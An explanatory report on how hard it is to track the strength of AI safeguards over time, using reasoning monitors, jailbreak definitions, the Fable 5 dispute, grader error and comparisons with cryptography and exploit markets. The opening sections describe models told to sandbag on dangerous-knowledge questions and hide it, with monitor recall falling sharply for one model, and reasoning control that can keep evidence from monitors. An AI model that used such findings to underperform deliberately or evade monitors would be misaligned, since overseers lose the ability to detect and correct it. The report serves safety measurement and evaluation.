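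Monitors that see only actions did better on Astra than on Sol. Part of the improvement is real, because Astra's final answers more often mention what influenced them. But in one test, where the model is told to secretly leak confidential figures, Astra scored better only because it hid them less skilfully. Astra was also harder to monitor than Sol at most lengths when the monitor could see both reasoning and actions, as OpenAI's own misalignment monitor does.

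OpenAI also tests whether models can control their reasoning on request, for instance by writing it only in lowercase letters. A model that can do this might also be able to keep incriminating thoughts out of its reasoning. Comparing the published scores over time can easily mislead, because GPT-5.5 has a different score in each of three system cards. The scores differ mostly because long chains of thought are harder to control and each card highlights a different length.

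| Published | Length of reasoning | GPT-5.5 | Newest model at the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2026 | 50,000 characters | 0.2% | 0.2% (GPT-5.5) |
| July 2026 | About 5,000 tokens | 0.4% | 1.3% (GPT-5.6 Sol) |
| September 2026 | 750 to 1,250 tokens | 1.7% | 60.9% (GPT-6 Astra) |

In the last column, control over reasoning seems to have risen about 300-fold in five months. In the last row alone, which compares the models at the same length, the rise is still large, at 36-fold. Most of it is recent, since Sol scored 16.1% on the same measure. The rise also wasn't steady, as GPT-5.5 had less control than the two models before it.

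AISI's own tests showed a change in the same direction, but with different numbers. According to the Astra card, Astra followed instructions about its reasoning 93% of the time, compared with 48% for Sol. AISI also found that the 50% time horizon on maths problems, when the model writes no reasoning, rose from 3.6 minutes for Sol to 30.9 minutes for Astra, although it warns that Astra may have seen some of the problems in training. A model that can do more without writing out its reasoning leaves less for a monitor to read. AISI did not test whether Astra gets past monitors, and makes no claim about its overall monitorability.

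OpenAI tested two monitors by telling models to underperform on purpose on 400 multiple-choice questions about dangerous knowledge without being detected. One monitor specialises in spotting underperformance from the model's reasoning, and the other is the first layer of OpenAI's general misalignment monitoring.

| Monitor | Recall on GPT-5.6 Sol | Recall on GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Specialised, reads reasoning only | Nearly 100% | Below 11% |
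| General, first layer | Close to zero | Close to zero |

The specialised monitor found the evidence in Sol's reasoning almost every time, so the general monitor's failure on Sol was a weakness in that monitor. With Astra, even the specialised monitor mostly failed, which suggests that the reasoning no longer contained that evidence. A chart of the specialised monitor's recall would show this change as a sharp drop, but a chart of the general monitor's recall would miss it, because that recall was near zero for both models.

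Task difficulty also matters. AISI has found that deliberate underperformance is harder to detect from a model's text when the task is harder. A series that used the same easy tasks every year could therefore show steady recall even as detection got worse on the harder work that newer models do.

These low figures come from tests in which OpenAI told the model to evade the monitor. When OpenAI told Astra only that its reasoning was monitored, recall on the same questions stayed about the same as when it didn't mention monitoring. OpenAI stresses that its findings on evasion come largely from such adversarial tests, and that Astra breaks safety and security restrictions less often than Sol. Monitors with access to both reasoning and actions also do well when the harmful actions are obvious. In one hacking test, such a monitor caught every attack by Astra on a target meant to be off limits.

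The monitored model can also affect how monitorable it appears. When OpenAI prompted Astra to be less monitorable in the impossible coding tasks, the monitor's recall on Astra's cheating fell, but prompting it to be more monitorable did not raise recall. The trend in recall could therefore be misleading if a model recognised monitorability tests and behaved differently in them.

A decline in monitorability also makes it harder to interpret other safety figures that depend on monitors. In OpenAI's replay of 54,218 coding tasks, the monitor flagged 73 of Sol's attempts at severity 3 or above and 34 of Astra's, a fall of 53%. OpenAI judged these cases from the models' reasoning. If the monitor's recall were half as high for Astra as for Sol, the flags would have halved even if the two models misbehaved equally often. False alarms could matter too, since a false positive rate of just 0.05% would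 produce about 27 flags. Astra probably does behave better than Sol, because it also did better in tests of the models' actions. In one test, Sol attacked off-limits systems in 55.4% of runs and Astra in none. But the 53% fall is a poor estimate of the improvement, because OpenAI doesn't give the monitor's recall on each model.

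## What counts as a break?

Measuring safeguard strength in hours, dollars or success rates requires deciding when a safeguard has failed. Testers use different criteria, and the choice can make the same safeguards seem to improve, get worse or stay the same.

The main choice in defining a universal jailbreak is how many requests it has to work on. AISI's timed biology tests required it to work on a high share of requests. Timm and colleagues require 54 of the 72 requests in a domain. Anthropic's 2025 bounty required detailed answers to all ten forbidden questions. For Claude Fable 5, Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* gives no number and describes a method that can "very broadly bypass the model's safeguards".

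Suppose a jailbreak has an 80% chance of working on each request, independently of the others, and the attacker gets one try per request. The jailbreak would pass FAR.AI's test nearly 90% of the time, but it would get all ten answers in Anthropic's bounty only about 10% of the time.

The next example, also invented, shows how this affects a trend. Safeguards improve steadily over three years, and three testers with different thresholds for a break record whether anyone broke the safeguards.

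| Year | Requests the best jailbreak works on | Threshold of 50% | Threshold of 75% | Threshold of 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95% | Broken | Broken | Broken |
| 2 | 80% | Broken | Broken | Held |
| 3 | 60% | Broken | Held | Held |

The first tester would report no progress in three years, and the third would report that developers had solved the problem by the second year.

Testers also disagree about whether a single answer counts as a break. Maple and colleagues found that some studies count any answer that isn't an explicit refusal, some count only a real attempt to respond, and some count only an answer that achieves the harmful aim. They give this as one reason they couldn't always reproduce published success rates. If a company replaced explicit refusals with harmless answers, its safeguards would seem weaker by the first standard and unchanged by the third.

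MLCommons gives each answer two scores from 0 to 2, one for whether it treats the harmful act as acceptable and one for whether it helps someone carry it out. An answer can condemn an attack and still explain how to do it. Rules for each category of harm then turn the scores into a verdict. FAR.AI's automated grader instead checks whether the answer complies, whether it is relevant, and whether it contains at least half the items on a list of harmful content. Neither standard requires an expert to confirm that the answer is correct. AISI warns that its compliance results don't show whether the information is accurate or whether a novice could use it.

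### The dispute over Claude Fable 5

These differences in definition became a matter of national policy in June 2026. Anthropic released Fable 5 on June 9, after thousands of hours of testing in which, it said, nobody had found a universal jailbreak. But *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), from the Washington think tank CNAS, cites Anthropic's model card as reporting that AISI developed a jailbreak for single exchanges within hours and extended it to longer agent tasks within days. Anthropic presumably considered this jailbreak too narrow to be universal. Depending on what counts as a jailbreak, the same round of testing can therefore support the claim that Fable 5 was broken within hours or the claim that it withstood thousands of hours of attempts.

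Soon after the launch, a hacker known as Pliny the Liberator claimed to have jailbroken Fable 5 and obtained useful information on hacking, chemistry and explosives. Anthropic told SecurityWeek that this wasn't a jailbreak of its safety systems. It said some of the published answers hadn't come from Fable 5 and the rest contained only general information from public sources. It also argued that persuading a model to continue after it refuses doesn't disable the separate classifiers that guard against the worst harms. That is a reasonable account of the risk, but it sets a higher bar for a jailbreak than most benchmarks do, since many would count an answer obtained after a refusal as a successful attack.

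The second claim had much larger consequences. Amazon researchers reported that they had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards and used it to identify several software vulnerabilities. In one case it also wrote code showing how to exploit the flaw. On June 12 the US government barred foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and its less restricted sibling, Mythos 5. Anthropic couldn't check users' nationality in real time, so it shut off both models for everyone.

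Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) argues that the finding was minor. When the company repeated the work with other models, several less capable ones found the same vulnerabilities, and all eight it tried, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same exploit demonstration. Anthropic says the finding falls within its "safety margin", the probably harmless requests that its classifiers block as a precaution. It had also warned that recalling models over narrow jailbreaks would stop every leading developer from releasing new ones.

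Katie Moussouris, who runs Luta Security, read the Amazon report at Anthropic's request. Luta Security's *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense* argues that the researchers did not bypass a guardrail at all, because they had asked for help that defenders need every day. Moussouris appeared to be the only outside expert who had read the report, so others could do little to check her judgement.

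Part of the government's case, according to CyberScoop, was that if American researchers could jailbreak the model, foreign adversaries could too. Axios' *Trump's Anthropic crackdown rattles cyber defenders* (2026) reports, citing people familiar with Amazon's concerns, that those concerns centred on the code demonstrating an exploit. Security teams often write such code to understand a flaw, but Anthropic also lists exploit development among the activities that Fable 5's classifiers should block. Moussouris herself says Fable 5 had refused a more direct request about the same code. If a model refuses a task and someone then gets it to do much the same task, most people would call that a jailbreak, even if a weaker model would have produced the same result without one.

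Anthropic has the better argument on severity, because its comparison with other models addresses what an attacker would have gained. It is less persuasive on whether the safeguards failed, because its own post describes the finding as a bypass and classifies it as a minor jailbreak.

The government lifted the controls on June 30, and Fable 5 returned the next day with a new classifier that blocks the reported technique more than 99% of the time. Anthropic says the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US government's AI testing body, examined the old and new safeguards and agreed that both were extraordinarily strong. By then, testers had broken Fable 5 at least three times in under a month by a loose definition of a break, and not at all by a strict one.

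### A scale for severity

Anthropic blamed part of the confusion on the lack of an agreed way to describe how serious a jailbreak is, and began drafting one with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. In July Anthropic published an early version for hacking, the Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS) scale. Its five levels run from CJS-0 (informational) through low, medium and high to CJS-4 (critical). A jailbreak's level depends on its total score on four axes.

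| Axis | Low score | High score |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | Existing tools or weaker models can do the same | The output greatly speeds up even experts |
| Breadth | Works on a single vulnerability | Works on many targets and kinds of attack |
| Ease of weaponization | Needs skilled prompting and many retries | Works on the first or second try |
| Discoverability | Takes months of specialist work, or a trusted reporter keeps it secret | Already public |

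If the capability gain is zero, scoring stops and the jailbreak is CJS-0. Otherwise the total sets a minimum level, and reviewers can assign a higher one, for example if the jailbreak exposes a critical flaw in widely used software or the developer has no quick fix.

Using the scale to count breaks would exclude many trivial cases. If Anthropic's tests are right, the Amazon finding gave attackers nothing they couldn't get elsewhere, so it would presumably be rated CJS-0 and left out of a count that started at CJS-1. A count of only universal jailbreaks would also leave out narrow ones that did serious damage.

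But a count based on severity wouldn't track the strength of safeguards. Anthropic illustrates this with Log4Shell, a software flaw that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that got a model to discover the flaw that month would have been serious, on the assumption that no other tool could have found it. The same jailbreak today would be CJS-0, even though the model does the same thing, because every scanner now detects Log4Shell. As freely available models get better at hacking, many jailbreaks of leading models will become less severe even if nobody improves a safeguard.

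Discoverability can also change a score overnight, when someone posts a secret jailbreak online. The jailbreak then counts as more severe, although the safeguard is no weaker than before.

Adding up the levels would also be misleading, because Anthropic intends each level to be several times as serious as the one below. If the factor is five, one CJS-4 jailbreak is as serious as 125 CJS-1 jailbreaks. If a year with ten CJS-1 jailbreaks were followed by a year with one CJS-4, a plain count would show a tenfold improvement, even though the second year was more than ten times as bad.

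Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* calls the CJS scale's four axes a solid foundation but doubts that a scale owned by the companies whose models it rates will be credible. It compares the scale to the Common Vulnerability Scoring System, which rates software flaws from 0 to 10. Many organisations used those scores to decide what to fix first, though the scores didn't reflect whether anyone was exploiting a flaw or could reach the affected system. The CJS scale similarly leaves out how a model is deployed, though the same jailbreak is far more dangerous in an agent that controls a company's servers than in a customer service chatbot.

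CNAS wants CAISI and the National Security Agency to assess jailbreaks, and it proposes four axes for doing so. Three resemble Anthropic's, but the fourth, depth, is whether a jailbreak works in a single exchange, a longer conversation or an extended agent task. The depth rating of AISI's jailbreak of Fable 5 would have risen within days. An assessor using CNAS's scale could therefore disagree with one using Anthropic's about whether the same jailbreak had become more serious.

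### Mistakes by the grader

Testers who agree on a definition still have to apply it to thousands of answers, usually with an automated grader. Timm and colleagues checked their grader against 600 answers labelled by people on their team. It matched the human labels on 89.0% of them. It wrongly flagged 2.3% of the answers that weren't jailbroken and missed 23.6% of those that were. These rates imply about 8 false alarms and 58 misses.

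With so many misses, FAR.AI's 75% threshold is much stricter than it looks. If the error rates were the same for every jailbreak, the formula from Chouldechova and colleagues would give:

measured rate = 0.764 × true rate + 0.023 × (1 − true rate)

The jailbreak would actually have to work on about 98% of requests for the measured rate to reach 75%. In hacking, where the grader missed only 11.4% of jailbroken answers, it would have to work on about 84%. In biology the grader missed 33%, so even a jailbreak that always worked would score about 67% on average and not count as universal.

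This could partly explain why FAR.AI found no universal jailbreaks in biology for Grok 4.5 or Gemini 3.1 Pro. It can't be the whole explanation, because the same grader counted ten for Grok 4.3, which also shows that its error rate varies between jailbreaks. The error rates are rough because, for two of the four models in the check, the team deliberately chose equal numbers of answers that the grader had passed and failed, unlike the mix in the full test. The comparison between Grok and Gemini is more reliable than the absolute numbers, since the grader missed similar shares of their jailbroken answers (23.0% for Grok 4.3 and 24.7% for Gemini).

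A change of grader from one year to the next could look like a change in robustness. The next table applies the error rates of two real graders to the same imaginary models. The MLCommons rates come from the judge's performance on its labelled set (16.4% missed, 37.9% wrongly flagged).

| True share of harmful answers | Reported with MLCommons's error rates | Reported with FAR.AI's error rates |
|---|---|---|
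| 10% | 42% | 10% |
| 50% | 61% | 39% |
| 90% | 79% | 69% |

A benchmark that switched from the first grader to the second would show a large drop in harmful answers, and the drop would be largest for the safest models. The two projects labelled different answers by different standards, so the table doesn't show which grader is better. But an error of this size could hide several years of real change, and the benchmark's owner could detect it only by running both graders on the same answers.

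### Are the answers any use?

An answer can satisfy every grader and still be wrong. Nikolić, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Jailbreak Tax*, measured how much accuracy models lose when someone jailbreaks them. Even experts find it hard to say whether instructions for a weapon would work, so the team used maths and biology questions with known answers. They made models treat these questions as forbidden, for instance by training them to refuse, then applied eight published jailbreaks and calculated:

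jailbreak tax = (normal accuracy − accuracy when jailbroken) / normal accuracy

The second accuracy figure covers only questions that the jailbroken model answered, so refusals don't affect it. The tax ranged from almost nothing to 92%, and a jailbreak's success rate didn't predict its tax. The tax was no smaller for larger models. Llama 3.1 with 405 billion parameters lost about as much accuracy as the versions with 8 billion and 70 billion.

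A year later, researchers at Anthropic reached a different conclusion about stronger models. In *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities*, Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested 28 jailbreaks on five science benchmarks. Claude Haiku 4.5 lost 33.1% of its accuracy on average, while Claude Opus 4.6 at maximum reasoning effort lost only 7.7%. Opus lost 2% of its accuracy under the automated attack that AISI introduced in February 2026.

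Both results could be right. The largest Llama model dates from 2024, and the tax may fade only in more capable models. The two teams also simulated different attackers. Most of the jailbreaks in the 2026 study came from experienced red-teamers, and for each jailbreak Zhu and colleagues used the best of ten ways to phrase the question.

The newer study is also limited. It covers one company's models, and its questions are harmless and multiple-choice, which is very different from helping someone through months of laboratory work. In a preliminary test on an agent task, several jailbreaks cut the performance of a version of Opus 4.6 by 40% on average. Yet the best jailbreak OpenAI found for GPT-5.6 Sol left its score on a hacking benchmark almost unchanged when blocking was off. The loss in performance seems to depend heavily on the jailbreak and the task, so Zhu and colleagues are right to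 advise developers not to rely on it as a protection.

Older success rates therefore probably overstate how much useful help attackers got, by an amount that varies between jailbreaks. Newer rates overstate it less, so a chart that joins the two could show safeguards improving when they hadn't. Suppose jailbreaks work on 90% of requests to a model with Haiku's average loss of accuracy, and on 65% of requests to a later model with Opus's. The success rate has fallen by more than a quarter. But multiplying each rate by the share of accuracy the model keeps gives 60% for both, so an attacker gets about the same share of each model's normal ability. The later model is also more capable, so its answers would be more dangerous.

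### Harmless requests

A system that refuses everything never breaks under any of these definitions, so a break rate should be reported with the false positive rate measured on the same version of the safeguards.

Anthropic hasn't published that pair of figures for Fable 5's hacking safeguards. At launch it said that the model's safeguards activated in under 5% of sessions on average, according to Help Net Security's *Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 is out for public use*. That figure includes requests the classifiers were right to block, so it isn't a false positive rate. It also can't be compared with the 0.05% of traffic that Anthropic's redesigned classifiers refused in January, because the January figure doesn't count sessions and Fable 5's classifiers cover more subjects.

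With the classifier Anthropic added after the Amazon report, one technique now fails over 99% of the time. Anthropic acknowledges that the classifier also flags more harmless requests during ordinary coding and debugging, but it doesn't say how many more, so we don't know how much it hinders defenders. Luta Security's *Fable 5 Is Back, But We're Still Slowing Down Defenders* points out that coding and debugging are defenders' daily work, and that most organisations will never qualify for the less restricted Mythos 5. Anthropic answers that wide safety margins let it release the model's other abilities sooner, and that a blocked user still gets a reply from Claude Opus 4.8.

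A wider safety margin can also increase the number of recorded breaks, because there are more blocks to get past. Suppose a classifier blocks 50 kinds of harmful request and 10 kinds of harmless one, and attackers get past it on 10% of each. That makes six breaks, five of them on harmful requests. The developer then widens the margin to 150 harmless kinds and improves the classifier, so that attackers succeed on only 4% of each. There are now eight breaks, but only two are on harmful requests. The safeguard has become better at stopping harm and much more annoying to use, but a count of breaks would suggest that it had got worse.

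Narrowing the margin of harmless requests that a safeguard blocks means that fewer answers count as jailbreaks. Fable 5 launched with a very broad biology classifier, and Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* describes how the company later rewrote its rules to let more harmless requests through. Anyone who tricked the model into answering one of those requests in June could have reported a jailbreak, but after the change the same request no longer required a trick.

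## Have other fields tracked the strength of their defences?

Some other fields have measured the strength of their defences over decades, even though their attackers also learn. Cryptography has the longest record, and research on image classifiers has a public leaderboard whose results can be compared from year to year. In software security, researchers have tried to use the price of a working attack as a measure.

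### Measuring encryption in bits

Encryption scrambles a message using a secret key, and an attacker with no better method can try every possible key. The Data Encryption Standard (DES), which the US government published in 1977, has 56-bit keys, so there are 2⁵⁶ of them, or about 72 quadrillion. One more bit would double the number of keys, and ten more would multiply it by 1,024. A system has a security level of λ bits if:

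work needed for the best known attack ≈ 2^λ

The level depends on the best attack, not on the length of the key. RSA, a widely used system, relies on the difficulty of factoring, which means finding the two prime numbers that multiply to give a much larger number. Factoring methods are far quicker than trying every key, so a 1,024-bit RSA key may offer only about as much security as an 80-bit key in a system like DES, according to Lenstra's 2004 handbook chapter *Key Lengths*.

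Bits keep the strength of the defence separate from the attacker's resources, which hours of red-teaming don't:

log₂(time to break) = security level − log₂(attacker's speed)

The security level changes only when someone finds a better attack, while the attacker's speed follows the price of computing. With DES, only the attacker's speed changed. A machine designed in 1980 to crack it would have cost $50 million and taken two days per key. A 1993 design would have cost $1 million and taken three and a half hours. The product of price and running time halved about every 17 months, close to the 18 months that Lenstra assumes for computing in general. Nobody had found a better general attack than trying every key, so DES did the job that an anchor model would do for safeguards.

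Prices alone would have been a misleading measure of cryptographic strength. *History of Cryptographic Key Sizes* (Smart and Thomé, 2021) estimates that the cost of finding a DES key quickly on Amazon's rented computers fell from $14,700 in 2012 to $4,500 in 2018, purely because Amazon charged less. FAR.AI's dollar measure for jailbreaks has the same problem, but cryptographers can also measure strength in bits, which don't depend on prices.

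### Projected key sizes and what followed

Lenstra and Verheul made the first systematic projections in *Selecting Cryptographic Key Sizes*, published in full in 2001. They assumed that DES was secure enough for businesses in 1982 and calculated how long a key must be to give the same protection in each later year. In their model, the computing power a dollar buys doubles every 18 months and attackers' budgets double every ten years. For RSA, better methods also halve the work of factoring every 18 months. Together, these three trends double the power of RSA attackers roughly every eight months.

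RSA's strength also has a public test. In 1991 the company behind the system published a list of numbers for people to try to factor.

| Year | Minimum RSA key, Lenstra and Verheul | Minimum RSA key, Lenstra's 2004 revision | Largest challenge number factored by then |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2000 | 952 bits | – | 512 bits (August 1999) |
| 2010 | 1,369 bits | 1,112 to 1,153 bits | 768 bits (December 2009) |
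| 2020 | 1,881 bits | 1,387 to 1,569 bits | 829 bits (February 2020) |
| 2026 | 2,236 bits | – | 896 bits (September 2026) |

The recommended keys were always much longer than the largest number anyone had publicly factored, because Lenstra and Verheul wanted cautious minimums and deliberately underestimated the work an attack would take.

We can also check the rates behind the projections by starting from the 512-bit result and applying the two 18-month rates, with no growth in budgets. The 768-bit number should then have been factored in early 2009, the 829-bit number in early 2011 and the 896-bit number in early 2013. The first date is less than a year off, but the last is more than 13 years too early. Even the first match is weaker than it looks, because the 768-bit number took almost 2,000 years of processor time, compared with at most 20 for the 512-bit one. Public factoring therefore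 improved more slowly than the model assumed. Official advice reflects this slower progress. According to *Cryptographic Key Length Recommendation* (Giry, 2020), the US standards agency, NIST, accepts 2,048-bit RSA keys until 2030, while Lenstra and Verheul's minimum for that year was 2,493 bits.

Records also depend on whether anyone tries to set them, so their dates don't reliably show when RSA weakened. Engineers working with AI tools set two records in September 2026, 16 days apart, after more than six years without a new one.

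### When someone finds a better attack

Lenstra and Verheul warned that "a single bright idea" could make any popular system much weaker than expected, as had happened before. In 1978 the inventors of RSA estimated that factoring a 100-digit number would take about a century of computing, but researchers factored one ten years later.

A worse case came in 2013, and a trend line drawn in 2012 would not have predicted it. Some newer encryption systems relied on the discrete logarithm, a problem related to factoring, in number systems that made their calculations especially efficient. In February a researcher solved a 1,778-bit case, far beyond earlier records, and by April the record was 6,120 bits. In June a team published a method whose work grows so slowly with key size that longer keys were little help. By the following January the record was 9,234 bits. Smart and Thomé write that a whole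 area of cryptography "had been destroyed" within a year.

The lattice results of November 2026 were less damaging. Lattice cryptography is a leading way to protect data from future quantum computers, and two of NIST's standards use it. Otto's *Anthropic's quantum research is a reason to pay attention* (2026) reports that Anthropic used unreleased Claude models to find a new quantum attack on some of the underlying problems. A panel of cryptographers, the Cryptography Incident Review Group, assessed the attack in its *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026). Against the standards at their present sizes, the new attack needs vastly more computing than older attacks, which are already far out of reach. But if someone scaled the standards up, their security against quantum computers would grow much more slowly than experts had believed.

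An invented example shows how both can be true. Suppose the old attack takes 2^(n/4) steps on a system of size n, and the new one takes 2^((log₂ n)³).

| Size n | Security level against the old attack | Security level against the new attack |
|---|---|---|
| 512 | 128 bits | 729 bits |
| 1,024 | 256 bits | 1,000 bits |
| 16,384 | 4,096 bits | 2,744 bits |

The new attack is useless at the two smaller sizes because the old one takes much less computation. At the largest size, the new attack is better, and the system is over a thousand bits weaker than its designers thought. The discovery doesn't change the system's strength today, but it means that strength grows more slowly with size than expected.

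On December 3, NIST said in its *Statement on Implications of Recent Research on Cryptographic Security* that it had assessed the results and remained confident in its standards. CIRG also recommends continuing to adopt the standards, but it expects the attack to improve soon and advises users to choose the highest security level they can support. It wants NIST to standardise more systems based on different mathematics, so that one discovery can't weaken them all.

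Secret discoveries are harder to allow for. Lenstra and Verheul assumed that unpublished attacks were many years ahead of published ones. Chowdhary (2026) reports in *Anthropic's Lattice Findings* that, in the same week as the lattice papers, Amazon, Apple, OpenAI and other companies joined the US National Security Agency in urging a fast move to quantum-resistant encryption. The Record, a security news site, reported that the official warning followed separate, unpublished discoveries about encryption now in use, which no public chart could have included.

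AI safeguards are also exposed to sudden discoveries, such as AISI's automated jailbreaking technique from February 2026. But safeguard researchers lack the theory that lets cryptographers make projections between discoveries. According to Smart and Thomé, key-size estimates need, among other things, a stable understanding of the best attack, good estimates of how the work it requires grows with size, and results from large real computations. Of these, safeguard researchers have only a small number of results.

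Before anyone tries to factor a number, experts can estimate how much computing it will take. Thomé, who helped set the 829-bit record, told Scientific American in *Was this record-setting encryption crack a fluke—or the new normal?* that the next number on the list, at 862 bits, should take roughly three times as much computing. Lenstra and Verheul's formula gives 2.6 times. Cook, in *New RSA number factored*, converts 862 bits to a security level of about 74 bits. But nobody can calculate how much longer an AI safeguard would last if its developer doubled the size of the classifier, so someone has to attack it to find out.

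### Image classifiers and a standard attack

An image classifier is a model that labels pictures. Since 2013 researchers have known that tiny changes to a picture, often invisible to people, can make a classifier label it wrongly. They measure protection against such changes by robust accuracy:

robust accuracy = pictures still labelled correctly under attack / all test pictures

If a model labels 90 of 100 pictures correctly, and an attacker can change its answer on 30 of those, its robust accuracy is 60%.

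The attacker must stay within a strict limit. In the most common test, on a set of small pictures called CIFAR-10, the attacker may change each colour value in each pixel by at most 8 on a scale from 0 to 255. This limit is part of the threat model, the description of what the attacker can do.

For years, published scores were far too high because researchers tested their own defences with weak attacks. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) examined nine defences from one leading conference and found that seven worked mainly by disrupting the usual attacks. Adaptive attacks broke six of those seven completely and the other partly. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (Tramèr and colleagues, 2020) got past all thirteen defences it examined, even though their inventors had tried adaptive attacks themselves.

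Croce and Hein introduced AutoAttack in 2020 to stop researchers from choosing attacks that made their defences look stronger than they were. It combines four attacks with fixed settings, and a defence fails on an image if any of the four succeeds. When they ran it on more than 50 published models, all but one scored lower than their developers had reported, often by more than 10%.

*RobustBench* (2020) turned this into a leaderboard by testing every model with the same pictures, limit on changes and attack. It leaves out defences that AutoAttack can't test reliably, such as those that add randomness. AutoAttack can still miss weaknesses, so if someone finds a stronger attack on a listed model, the maintainers can record the lower score.

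Under this test, a leading model from 2018 has a robust accuracy of about 44%. The best models reached about 66% in 2020 and 74% in 2024. The share of pictures on which the leading model fails therefore fell from 56% to 34% to 26%. That share would halve about every three years at the 2018–2020 pace, but only about every ten years at the 2020–2024 pace. These results form a trend line for a defence, and they show progress slowing.

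Like many jailbreak bounties, the leaderboard doesn't show how much the protection reduces performance in ordinary use. Robust models usually label unaltered pictures less accurately than ordinary models do, and RobustBench includes no ordinary models for comparison. *VanillaBench* (2026) adds them and finds that the newest robust models lose less accuracy than early ones did, but that the loss is still substantial, especially on harder sets of pictures.

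Unlike a fixed list of jailbreaks, AutoAttack is a fixed procedure that works out new changes for each picture and model, so memorising last year's attacks doesn't help. Researchers can also download the listed models and test them again years later.

Most of this would be hard to copy for chatbots. AutoAttack has full access to the models it tests, but companies run the best-defended chatbots on their own servers and keep changing them. The image tests set a numerical limit on how much a picture may be altered, and there is no comparable limit on what a person can type. AutoAttack can also check each answer against the picture's known label, while a chatbot's answer needs a grader to decide whether it was harmful. Both fields, though, have a history of defences that looked strong until a skilled attacker studied them.

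### The price of a working exploit

Schechter (2002), in *Quantitatively Differentiating System Security*, proposed measuring software's security by its "cost to break", the lowest expected cost for anyone to find and exploit a flaw in it. Markets could reveal this cost without any theory of how attacks work.

Suppose a company offers $50,000 for any flaw in its program, fixes each one reported, and keeps the offer open until the reports stop. By Schechter's reasoning, the program now costs at least $50,000 to break, because anyone able to find a flaw for less would have claimed the reward. The company then buys a working attack on a competitor's program for $20,000. The competitor's program costs at most $20,000 to break, since a criminal could have bought the same attack at that price. The company has shown that its program is more secure than the competitor's, at least until the competitor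 fixes the flaw.

Paying a fixed reward for every flaw could be expensive, so Schechter suggested starting low and raising the reward over time. A tester who waits for a higher price risks losing the sale to someone else. *Bug Auctions* (Ozment, 2004) treats this market as an auction and uses auction theory to make it more efficient and harder to manipulate.

The reasoning works only if enough capable people know about the reward and want it. The resulting bound can also be loose. In Anthropic's first big bounty, the prize of up to $15,000 went unclaimed, so by Schechter's method the prototype cost at least that much to break. But at $50 an hour, the lower bound of about 1,000 hours per break comes to $50,000. People also look for flaws out of curiosity and for reputation, so a small prize can attract work worth much more.

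Prices for attacks on phones have risen. Zerodium, a broker that bought secret flaws, offered up to $1.5 million for a remote takeover of an iPhone in 2016 and $2 million in 2019. In 2024 another broker, Crowdfense, offered $5 million to $7 million. Apple raised its own top reward from $200,000 in 2016 to $1 million in 2019 and $2 million in 2025.

Phones have probably become harder to break into, but these figures can't show by how much. The brokers' figures are advertised offers from two different companies, and the prices they actually pay are mostly secret. Apple's fivefold increase in 2019 reflected a decision about its budget, not a fivefold improvement in iPhone security.

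Demand can raise a price even if the software stays the same. A government agency will pay millions for a way into a phone its targets carry, but nothing for a way into one nobody uses. Supply matters too. In 2020 Zerodium stopped buying several kinds of iPhone attack for a few months because it had too many offers. The surplus was useful evidence that those attacks had become easier to find, but it would not have shown up in the old list price.

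Legal risk also keeps people out of the market. According to The Register (2005), a researcher planned a public auction site for software flaws in about 2003 but dropped it a few days before launch over liability concerns. If honest sellers stay away, prices partly reflect the risk of being sued or arrested.

AI companies already run bounties, so they could use Schechter's method, but demand would distort the results even more than it does for phones. A jailbreak is worth more when the model is more capable. If a new model were twice as useful to criminals and its safeguards were as strong as before, the price of a jailbreak could rise, and a chart of prices would make the safeguards look stronger.

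### What made tracking possible

Tracking worked best where the threat was narrow, the attack was standard and the target stayed the same. DES and the RSA challenge numbers never changed, and what counted as breaking them was exactly defined. RobustBench deliberately created similar conditions. Phone software changes every few weeks and attackers can use any method, so the prices of phone exploits are hard to interpret.

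These conditions also make a measure less realistic. Lenstra and Verheul observe that nearly all failures of encryption in practice come from badly designed protocols and poor passwords, not short keys. Few real attackers limit themselves to changing each pixel by at most 8 steps out of 255. An AI safeguard tested under equally strict conditions could have a reliable trend line, but attackers could still use any method the test left out.

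## Does the evidence show that defences lag behind capabilities?

People who work on AI safety often say that defences lag behind capabilities, although nobody has a trend line for the defences. For example, FAR.AI wrote in its summary of a research meeting, *San Diego Alignment Workshop 2025* (2025), that "current defenses lag behind accelerating capabilities". "Lag" can mean at least three things, and each needs different evidence.

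| Meaning of "lag" | Evidence it needs |
|---|---|
| Safeguards improve more slowly than capabilities | Measurements of both over the same period, for the same kind of misuse, in comparable units |
| Safeguards fall short of what present capabilities require | An estimate of the harm that gets past them, and a decision about how much is acceptable |
| Safeguards arrive after the capability they guard against | The date a model became dangerous, and the date an adequate safeguard was in place |

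Defences can lag behind capabilities even while improving faster. Suppose a flood wall starts a metre too low and grows by 10 centimetres a year, while the river rises by five. The wall will take 20 years to catch up, and the town will still flood during that time.

### One report, two headlines

AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* of December 2025 has been cited as evidence both for and against a lag. The UK government's press release, *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, described "huge strides" and a "roughly 40-fold improvement" in safeguards. Trade press headlines were similar, such as CIR Magazine's *AI safeguards ‘improving’ as systems advance*. Eight days after the press release, a blog post from the audit firm BABL AI drew the opposite conclusion in its title, *UK Report Warns Frontier AI Capabilities Are Advancing Faster Than Safety Safeguards*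 (Werner, 2025).

Each account relies on real findings. The government's 40-fold figure comes from AISI's 10-minute and seven-hour tests, though the press release doesn't mention that the 10-minute attack was already public. Werner points to the eight-month doubling in the length of hacking tasks, the universal jailbreaks AISI found in every system, and the uneven progress between companies. The findings Werner cites show that capabilities were growing fast and that safeguards could be bypassed, but not that safeguards were improving more slowly than capabilities.

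AISI itself made neither claim. It described significant progress in the safeguards of certain systems, particularly against biological misuse, and said that vulnerabilities remained.

### Better, but good enough?

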